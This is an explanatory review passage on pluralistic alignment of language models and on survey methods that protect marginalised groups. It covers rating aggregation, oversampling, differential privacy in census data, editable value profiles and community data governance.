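In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) object to relying on country labels alone, because people within a country disagree so much. They describe each World Values Survey respondent by 11 traits, including country, age, income, occupation and religion, and train a model to predict the person's answers to 16 questions. The training data has 56,152 examples from ten countries.

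To remove noise, they keep only combinations of traits for which everybody gave the same answer. They measure agreement with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of people with the same traits who chose option i. H is zero only if they all chose the same option. If two people share all 11 traits but one says religion is very important and the other says it isn't, the method discards both answers.

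But only 32.8% of the examples involve a set of traits that more than one respondent has. For the rest, the "consensus" is one person's answer. So the method removes disagreement among respondents who share the same traits, but otherwise treats one person's opinion as typical of everyone with those traits. This is especially likely to happen with members of small minorities, because they are more likely to have a set of traits that no other respondent has.

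The trained model predicted 48.6% of answers correctly for combinations of traits it had not seen, about the same as GPT-4o, a larger and older model, at 48.5%. The test data had been through the same filter, so the model was wrong more than half the time even with known disagreements removed. It did worst on the questions that divide people most. In a smaller version of the model, the strict filter raised accuracy to 47.9%, compared with 46.5% when the majority's answer was kept. Zhu, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles describe social roles rather than individuals, and that some marginalised cultural groups may be under-represented.

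Developers could instead concentrate on the groups that a model represents worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared three models with 63 types of people from three countries, defined by sex, age and education. They retrained Bielik, a Polish model, on fewer than 1,200 examples from the five types it fitted worst. Its error fell by 16.8%, and it fitted all five types better. Those five types were older Americans, but after retraining, the five worst-fitted types were older Chinese people. Some group will always come last, so this change alone doesn't prove that the model fitted older Chinese people less well than before. However, from a breakdown by country, the researchers concluded that retraining had moved the error rather than removed it.

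### Ratings from chosen groups

Another option is to collect people's ratings of real AI answers, along with information about who those people are. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Most then held about six conversations each with a selection of 21 models, on subjects they chose, and rated the replies from 1 to 100. All spoke English and worked through the same online platform, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

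Which model ranked best depended on whom the researchers asked. Among 21 models, one rose seven places when the ranking included only participants from Africa, and another fell seven places when it included only participants from Asia. Small samples also gave unstable rankings, so some of this movement is probably chance.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from their American sample, picked the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how other participants had rated it. When all 100 were men, people who weren't men tended to be worse off. When all 100 were white, the whole population appeared to do slightly better than when the 100 were representative, but people who weren't white did worse. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction might therefore conclude that a panel should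 exclude minorities.

No model would have been most people's first choice. When Americans saw the most popular model's reply beside three others, they picked it at most 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance.

Raters can also choose only among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compared 15,000 people in five countries with 21 leading models and found that people's preferences varied much more than the models' answers. If all the candidate answers express similar values, recruiting more varied raters reveals little about what they would have preferred. The study found that prompting a model to generate deliberately different answers helped considerably.

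### Who rates, and what happens when they disagree

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested both questions with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The researchers used a model without safety training so that some answers would be offensive.

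People who rated the same answer gave it different scores 85% of the time. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models on each group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced answers that were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those from models trained on men's ratings. Models trained on liberal or white participants' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings, respectively.

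Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, and the researchers had checked its scores against experts' judgements. They did not ask Black participants to rate the models trained on their own preferences. Those participants had already seen more emotional awareness in the original answers, so a model that changed less might suit them well. The scores therefore don't establish that white raters are better at teaching emotional awareness.

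The way the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. They trained models on toxicity ratings combined in five ways and measured how much toxicity fell:

| What the training data kept | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| The first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

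Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Requiring full agreement did worst, probably in part because it discarded most of the data. Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, which suggests the main benefit came from letting a strong objection affect the score rather than from keeping each opinion separate. A five-point scale also worked better than a yes-or-no scale.

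This is good evidence against taking a majority vote before training, at least when the aim is to reduce offensive answers. It is weaker evidence that minorities get a model closer to their values, because the test measured toxicity, not each group's satisfaction. Training on pooled ratings still produces a single model. As with the Borda count implicit in ordinary preference training, a small group's ratings can influence that model without the group's views ever appearing in the answers.

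### What should a model match?

All these methods need a target, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Some want a single compromise that most people can accept. Some want a model's answers to vary in the same proportions as the population's. Others want each community to be able to adjust the model to its own values.

A single compromise is the easiest option to inspect, and it treats everyone the same. Companies must also choose a default behaviour, and one based on public views is easier to defend than one based only on employees' views. But the same people can lose out every time. If 20% of users consistently want something different, a compromise that ignores them can still get a high average rating. The researchers who introduced OpenAI's method of training on human feedback conceded, in a passage Peter and Devlin quote, that no system can match everyone's preferences at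 once.

Matching the population's spread of answers would give those 20% a share of the model's responses. If 60% of people think parents should live with their adult children and 40% don't, the model would recommend it in 60% of its responses. This makes sense for a model that imitates a survey, but a person who asks for advice gets only one answer, and the side it takes would depend on chance.

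The more serious objection is that a model would faithfully copy a majority's prejudice. A model that matched Pew's figure for Nigeria would call homosexuality morally unacceptable in 96% of its answers, including to gay Nigerians who asked it for help. PLURAL's method already writes replies that defend a respondent's prejudices and other objectionable views, such as that men should have more right to a job than women or that bribery is justifiable. Agarwal and colleagues say they did this on purpose, to avoid imposing their own values, and they leave others to decide how to use the data.

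This also complicates the European results, in which religious people's views were further from the models' answers. Wightman and colleagues note that some of the questions were about gender equality and same-sex couples. Closing that part of the gap could mean training models to be less tolerant of gay people. Agarwal and colleagues found that their training hardly changed the models' scores on gender equality, possibly because existing safety training counteracted it. A developer who treats every gap as a bias would have to consider that effect of safety training a fault.

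A model that communities can adjust would not need to give everyone the same answer. Peter and Devlin favour giving communities more of this control, and argue that companies otherwise spread their own views through products used worldwide. But somebody has to decide who speaks for a community, and they also point out that cultures develop through argument among their members. If religious leaders set the values for a local model, women or gay people in that community could be worse off than under a distant company's default. Inferring a user's values from their country may also stereotype the many people who differ from the national average.

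The best target may depend on what the model is for. Peter and Devlin contrast a chatbot that helps people decide how to vote with a character in a computer game. The chatbot should explain the parties' positions accurately to all voters, whatever most of them believe, while the character could reasonably hold views that few players share. Similarly, a model that predicts survey results has to report prejudice accurately, as a pollster does, but a model that advises someone about a job or a marriage has no such reason to repeat it.

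## What protects marginalised groups from being misrepresented?

Researchers can reduce a profile's mistakes about a small group by interviewing more of the group's members, letting them help choose the questions, publishing their answers separately and giving them a way to correct the result. All of this takes time or money, and publishing more detail about a small group can expose the people in it.

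### Interviewing more of the group

Oversampling means interviewing extra members of a group and then weighting them back down, as Pew did with Asian Americans. *For Many Black Americans, Family Extends Beyond Birth and Legal Ties* (Cox, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) draws on a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey that oversampled Black adults. Pew's own panel supplied 3,657 respondents, including 1,057 Black adults. Pew added 3,214 Black adults from a panel run by SSRS, another research company, for a total of 4,271 Black respondents.

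Quadrupling the number of interviews halved the margin of error for Black adults, which Pew reports as 2.2 points. With only the original 1,057 interviews, it would have been about 4.4 points, assuming weighting reduced precision by the same proportion.

Oversampling came under suspicion during the 2016 presidential campaign. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* explains why weighting removes oversampling's effect on national figures. In the 2025 survey, 77% of Black adults and 63% of other adults said they considered someone unrelated to them to be family. Black adults were about 62% of the respondents, so the unweighted national figure would be about 72%. Weighting them to their actual share of American adults, roughly 14%, gives 0.14 × 77 + 0.86 × 63, or about 65%.

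The extra interviews add little to the national figure. Its margin of error of 2.1 points corresponds to an effective sample size of about 2,200, less than a third of the 6,871 people who answered. The extra interviews also don't give Black adults more say in the national result, which depends on the aggregation rule.

Surveys that include many members of a group let researchers see disagreement within it. In one such survey, 58% of Black adults said they generally consider other Black people in the United States their brothers or sisters. The figure was 65% among those who said being Black was very or extremely important to them, and 38% among the rest. An ordinary survey of 1,000 people would include only about 140 Black respondents, which would make such a gap hard to measure precisely.

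The main cost of surveying a small group is finding its members. If a group makes up 1% of the population, pollsters who contact people at random have to screen about 100 to find one member, according to Pew Research Center's *When surveying small populations, some approaches are more inclusive than others*. Refusals raise that number. Pollsters can save money by sampling more heavily in neighbourhoods where many members live, then weighting the results to correct for this.

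Cheaper ways of recruiting respondents tend to miss particular kinds of people. For a survey of Asian Americans in 2022–23, Pew recruited some respondents at random and others from lists of people with Asian surnames. Only 24% of those from the lists were born in the United States, compared with 31% of the random sample and 30% of all Asian Americans. The lists also rely on credit records, which often omit young and poor people. Asking respondents to recruit their friends leaves out members with few ties to the group, and open recruitment attracts impostors. One team trying to survey army veterans online found that over 80% of its respondents had misrepresented their credentials.

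### Recruiting from the community itself

When members of a group are hard to find, researchers may instead study a similar community or whichever part of the group is easiest to reach. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested both shortcuts in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, using a dataset called Re³Culture. They recruited more than 150 people from each of four cultures: China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They decided who belonged to each culture using a combination of criteria, including nationality, ethnicity, length of residence, main language and how people described themselves. They also sought a spread of ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups, though they don't claim that their sample is representative of each population.

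They then compared each community's full sample with various substitutes. A small random subset of the community matched the full sample better than another culture's answers did. This comparison slightly favours the random subsets, because they were drawn from the sample they were compared with. But subgroups of a single age, gender, region or ethnicity were drawn from it too, and they also matched it less well than random subsets did. On a standard values questionnaire, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, not far below the 0.354 between cultures. Fifty people from across a community may therefore describe it better than a much larger number of its students.

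Language models were poor substitutes too. Even when prompted with a culture and demographic details, their responses varied less than the participants'. In Singapore, they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian participants better than those from smaller groups, such as Eurasians.

Participants answered twice, once for themselves and once as they thought their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar, but the models' answers were usually closer to the community set. Yao and colleagues warn that people describing their community may favour its most visible norms and repeat stereotypes. The same risk arises when a researcher interviews only a community's spokesperson.

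Participants also helped decide what the study asked about by picking situations from a prepared list. They could answer only about situations they had rated as realistic, important in their culture and likely to distinguish it from other cultures. Singaporeans chose religious topics more often than the average for the four cultures. The choice of situations matters because people's answers to the general values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a real situation only about 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants gave more weight to conformity than to independence on law and social justice, but did the reverse on personal life choices.

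However, the community had limited control over the questions. Before participants saw the list, language models had removed questions on which they found no cultural disagreement, so they could have removed concerns they failed to detect. Choosing distinctive situations also makes cultures look more different than they are in everyday life.

### Publishing each group's results

Reporting only the total can hide the views of even a well-sampled group. Readers need a separate result and margin of error for each group, as well as the details that any profile should disclose. Pew's methodology for a June 2026 survey comes close. It states that the survey covered adults outside institutions and offered interviews in English and Spanish, and that the address list Pew recruits from covers an estimated 90–98% of the population. It gives separate margins for men, women, supporters of each party,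 and people who do and don't use chatbots. But it gives none for Asian adults, even though Pew oversampled them, so readers have to ask for that figure.

Margins also let readers judge whether two groups really differ. For two separate groups, the margin of error for the gap between them is:

√(first group's margin² + second group's margin²)

For Black and non-Black adults in the 2025 survey, this is √(2.2² + 2.5²), or about 3.3 points, so the 14-point gap in the share of people who have an unrelated family member is much too large to be due to chance.

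If a publisher reports estimates for 20 groups with 95% margins of error, and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one true figure lies outside its margin. Someone who scans the table for the most surprising group will often pick out a fluke. Registering the comparisons in advance reduces this risk. When a group is too small for a useful estimate, the publisher can say so in its row rather than drop it, because readers will probably assume that the national figure applies to a missing group.

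### Why more detail means less privacy

If a report on a small town breaks answers down by religion, sex and age, and the town has only one Sikh woman over 65, anyone who knows her can read her opinions in the table. Deleting her row may not help, since a reader can recover it by subtracting the other rows from the total.

The US Census Bureau faces this problem on a huge scale, because the law forbids it to publish anything that identifies an individual's data. Researchers have shown that attackers can rebuild individual records from tables protected by the older methods, according to *SafeTab-H* (2025), which describes the protection of one set of tables from the 2020 census. For many of its 2020 tables, the Bureau therefore adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise to the counts. In its basic form, the noise has to satisfy this rule for every possible result:

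probability of the result with your true record ≤ e^ε × probability of the same result with a different record in its place

A smaller ε gives more protection. When ε is 0.1, changing one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so the published table reveals very little about that person.

The noise has to be large enough to hide one person however many people are in the group, so it distorts small groups most. An error of 5 people hardly matters in a count of 5,000 but is a quarter of a count of 20. In the 2020 census, the error was 24.79% of the population in urban census blocks, the smallest areas, but only 0.31% in counties with fewer than 1,000 people, according to *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024). Alabama sued to stop the new system, arguing in part that it would make voting districts that protect minorities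 harder to draw. *Impacts of Census Differential Privacy for Small-Area Disease Mapping* (2022) raises a similar worry about health. Officials look for high-risk groups by dividing cases by population. If a neighbourhood has 5 cases among 100 members of a group, but the published population count is 80, the rate appears to be 6.25% instead of 5%.

The Bureau has some ways to limit the damage. For the tables in *SafeTab-H*, it set accuracy targets for population groups and designed the noise to meet them. It also knows how much noise it added, so it can tell readers how far to trust a count. *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (Cumings-Menon, Ashmead and colleagues, 2023) describes plans to release confidence intervals. Outside the smallest areas, the noise is also small compared with older problems, such as the 2020 census missing roughly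 5% of Latinos.

Differential privacy hides what one person's record adds to a table, but outsiders can still use what the table reveals about a whole group to make guesses about its members. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) found that analysts could still predict individuals' race accurately after the Census Bureau had added noise to the data.

### Privacy when a model learns from a survey

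A language model trained on survey answers can also leak information about groups. Qi and colleagues trained one on average World Values Survey answers from different regions and showed that someone with access to the trained model had a high chance of telling which region a set of answers came from. The attack did not expose individual respondents.

They then tested three kinds of protective noise. The most accurate was randomised response, which sometimes replaces a group's answer with a random alternative before training. For a question with four options, the chance of a replacement is 3 ÷ (e^ε + 3), which is about 52% when ε is 1 but less than 1 in 2,000 when ε is 9. The method's best result was an average error of 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly better than the 0.092 without protection. But this was with ε at 16, where the method would almost certainly leave all 1,500 training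 answers unchanged, so it is evidence that very weak protection does not reduce accuracy. In a second test, on national opinion surveys, training with ε at 1 achieved only about 40% of the improvement that unprotected training did.

Another of the methods, the exponential mechanism, chooses each group's answer by a weighted lottery. If people can answer only yes or no, the odds in favour of the more popular answer are:

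e^(ε × lead ÷ 2)

Here the lead is how many more people chose the most common answer than the other one. Suppose 60% of a group say yes and ε is 0.1. In a group of 2,000, the lead is 400 and the lottery picks yes practically every time. In a group of 20, the lead is only 4 and the lottery picks yes 55% of the time. Qi and colleagues did not compare groups of different sizes, but if a developer used this method to protect everyone equally, the results would stop reflecting small groups' values first.

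### Letting people correct their own descriptions

The people a profile describes are often the first to notice that it is wrong. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) suggests a form of profile that people could read and change. Each profile is a short text about the values of one person, not a population. A language model uses some of the person's past ratings, such as which comments they found offensive, to describe the values that might explain them. A second model uses only this description to predict how the person would rate something new.

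On the four largest of six datasets, the descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. In four of the five datasets that recorded demographic traits, the descriptions predicted people's ratings better than those traits did. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where knowing someone's political affiliation helped a lot.

A person could correct the description because it is in plain language. Suppose a disabled woman rates several jokes about disability as harmless because disabled comedians wrote them. The model might describe her as not minding mockery of disabled people, and she could replace that with her actual view. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that different values can produce the same ratings and that the model may guess which ones a person holds.

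Sorensen and colleagues propose letting people edit their profiles, but they did not test this with users and leave how well represented people feel to later work. A language model could tell which of two profiles had produced a given prediction with 80–96% accuracy, so an edit should at least have an understandable effect. But some people may not want a company to infer their values at all. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it may be better to let people write their own profiles, for example through an interview, and choose what to reveal.

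### Community control of data

The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, give Indigenous peoples a collective say in who may collect their data and how it may be used. Individual corrections don't settle those questions. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote the principles to complement open-data principles, which aim to make data easy to find and reuse but barely address who benefits. A survey team that followed CARE would agree with an Indigenous authority on what to ask, who keeps the answers, and whether to publish a breakdown that could harm the community.

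Peter and Devlin cite a Māori community that built its own dataset and licenses it, so it decides who may use the data and on what terms. They imagine a community doing the same with AI by training a small add-on that makes a model portray its members as they wish. The community would license the add-on to game companies and withdraw the licence if it disliked a storyline. Peter and Devlin concede that not every community has the money, time or expertise to do this.

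As with locally adjusted models, whoever speaks for the community could misuse this control, for instance to block an embarrassing finding. An agreement made before the survey can limit this, for example by letting the authority add its own response to a finding but not suppress it.

### Participation without power

Critics object that organisations can invite a group to take part, use its contributions and change nothing important. They call this "participation washing", which *RelAItionship Building* (2025) describes as a way to manufacture consent for decisions made undemocratically. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a review that placed recent projects on Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", a scale that runs from token involvement to citizen control. Most of the projects only informed or consulted people. According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), people also tend to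 experience participation as tokenistic if it begins after an organisation has fixed its goals and data. It recommends involving residents when a city commissions or buys an AI system, while they can still influence its purpose.

One way to protect a group from being misrepresented is to make its influence checkable and binding. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a public record that links each contribution to the change it led to and to a test that anyone can repeat. Suppose wheelchair users report that a city's route planner sends them up stairs. The record would link their report to the correction, and the city would run the same test on every new version. If a version failed, the users' representatives could suspend the feature. Mushkani examined documents from four urban AI projects and found recurring gaps in how they recorded participation.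 The proposal has had only a basic technical check, so nobody knows whether a city would give residents this power.

Full control isn't always the right aim. Peter and Devlin argue against handing a chatbot that advises voters over to the parties or citizens who help design it, because someone has to keep it fair to everyone. But consultation without binding power is a weak safeguard for a group that the organisation has a reason to ignore.

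### Being asked too often, and not wanting to be counted

Oversampling means more survey work for the people it is meant to help. For the June 2025 survey, Pew invited every Black member and every non-Hispanic Asian member of its panel, but only some of the other members. A year later it again invited every non-Hispanic Asian member. In a small community, one research team after another may ask the same few people to take part without ever showing them a result.

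Pollsters can ask less of each member of a small group by recruiting more of them, and researchers can reuse existing answers, with permission, before asking for new ones. Both can also pay participants. Pew offered its panelists between $5 and $20, depending partly on how hard their part of the population is to reach. Mushkani argues that without payment, participation favours people with spare time and money, and proposes paying contributors for as long as their tests remain useful. But payment can also pressure poor people to take part, as Mushkani notes, or encourage false claims, as the fake veterans illustrate.

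Some people would rather not be counted. An undocumented migrant, or a gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality, has good reason to avoid being listed. Even an anonymous table can do harm if a hostile official can use it to find out which district such people live in. Better sampling doesn't address this objection, and researchers should accept a refusal. But refusing can also hurt the group, because officials may then plan without it or rely on somebody else's guess about it. Publishers can at least report how many people declined, so that readers don't mistake their silence for agreement.

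### Do fixed categories harden identities?

To oversample a group or report its results, researchers first have to decide who belongs to it. Peter and Devlin warn that rigid categories clash with fluid identities, and that a combination of traits can have effects that the separate traits don't. Older working-class people may be wary of authority in a way that neither older people nor working-class people are in general, so a researcher can't work out their views by combining the averages for those two groups.

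People also change how they describe themselves. When SSRS asked its panelists about their race again for the 2025 survey, 99 who had earlier identified as Black no longer did, and SSRS turned them away. They were about 3% of those who answered the question, and some of the 99 may have made a mistake in one of their answers.

Researchers can loosen demographic categories without abandoning them. Pew counted anyone who identified as Black, alone or in combination with another race or Hispanic identity, and asked how important being Black was to them. Sorensen and colleagues instead grouped people by their described values, arguing that it is fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by traits they didn't choose. In a dataset of toxicity ratings, the resulting groups cut across age, ethnicity and every other recorded trait, so sorting people by those traits would have hidden the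 main disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues still recommend collecting demographic data, because without it nobody could check whether a method describes some groups less well than others.
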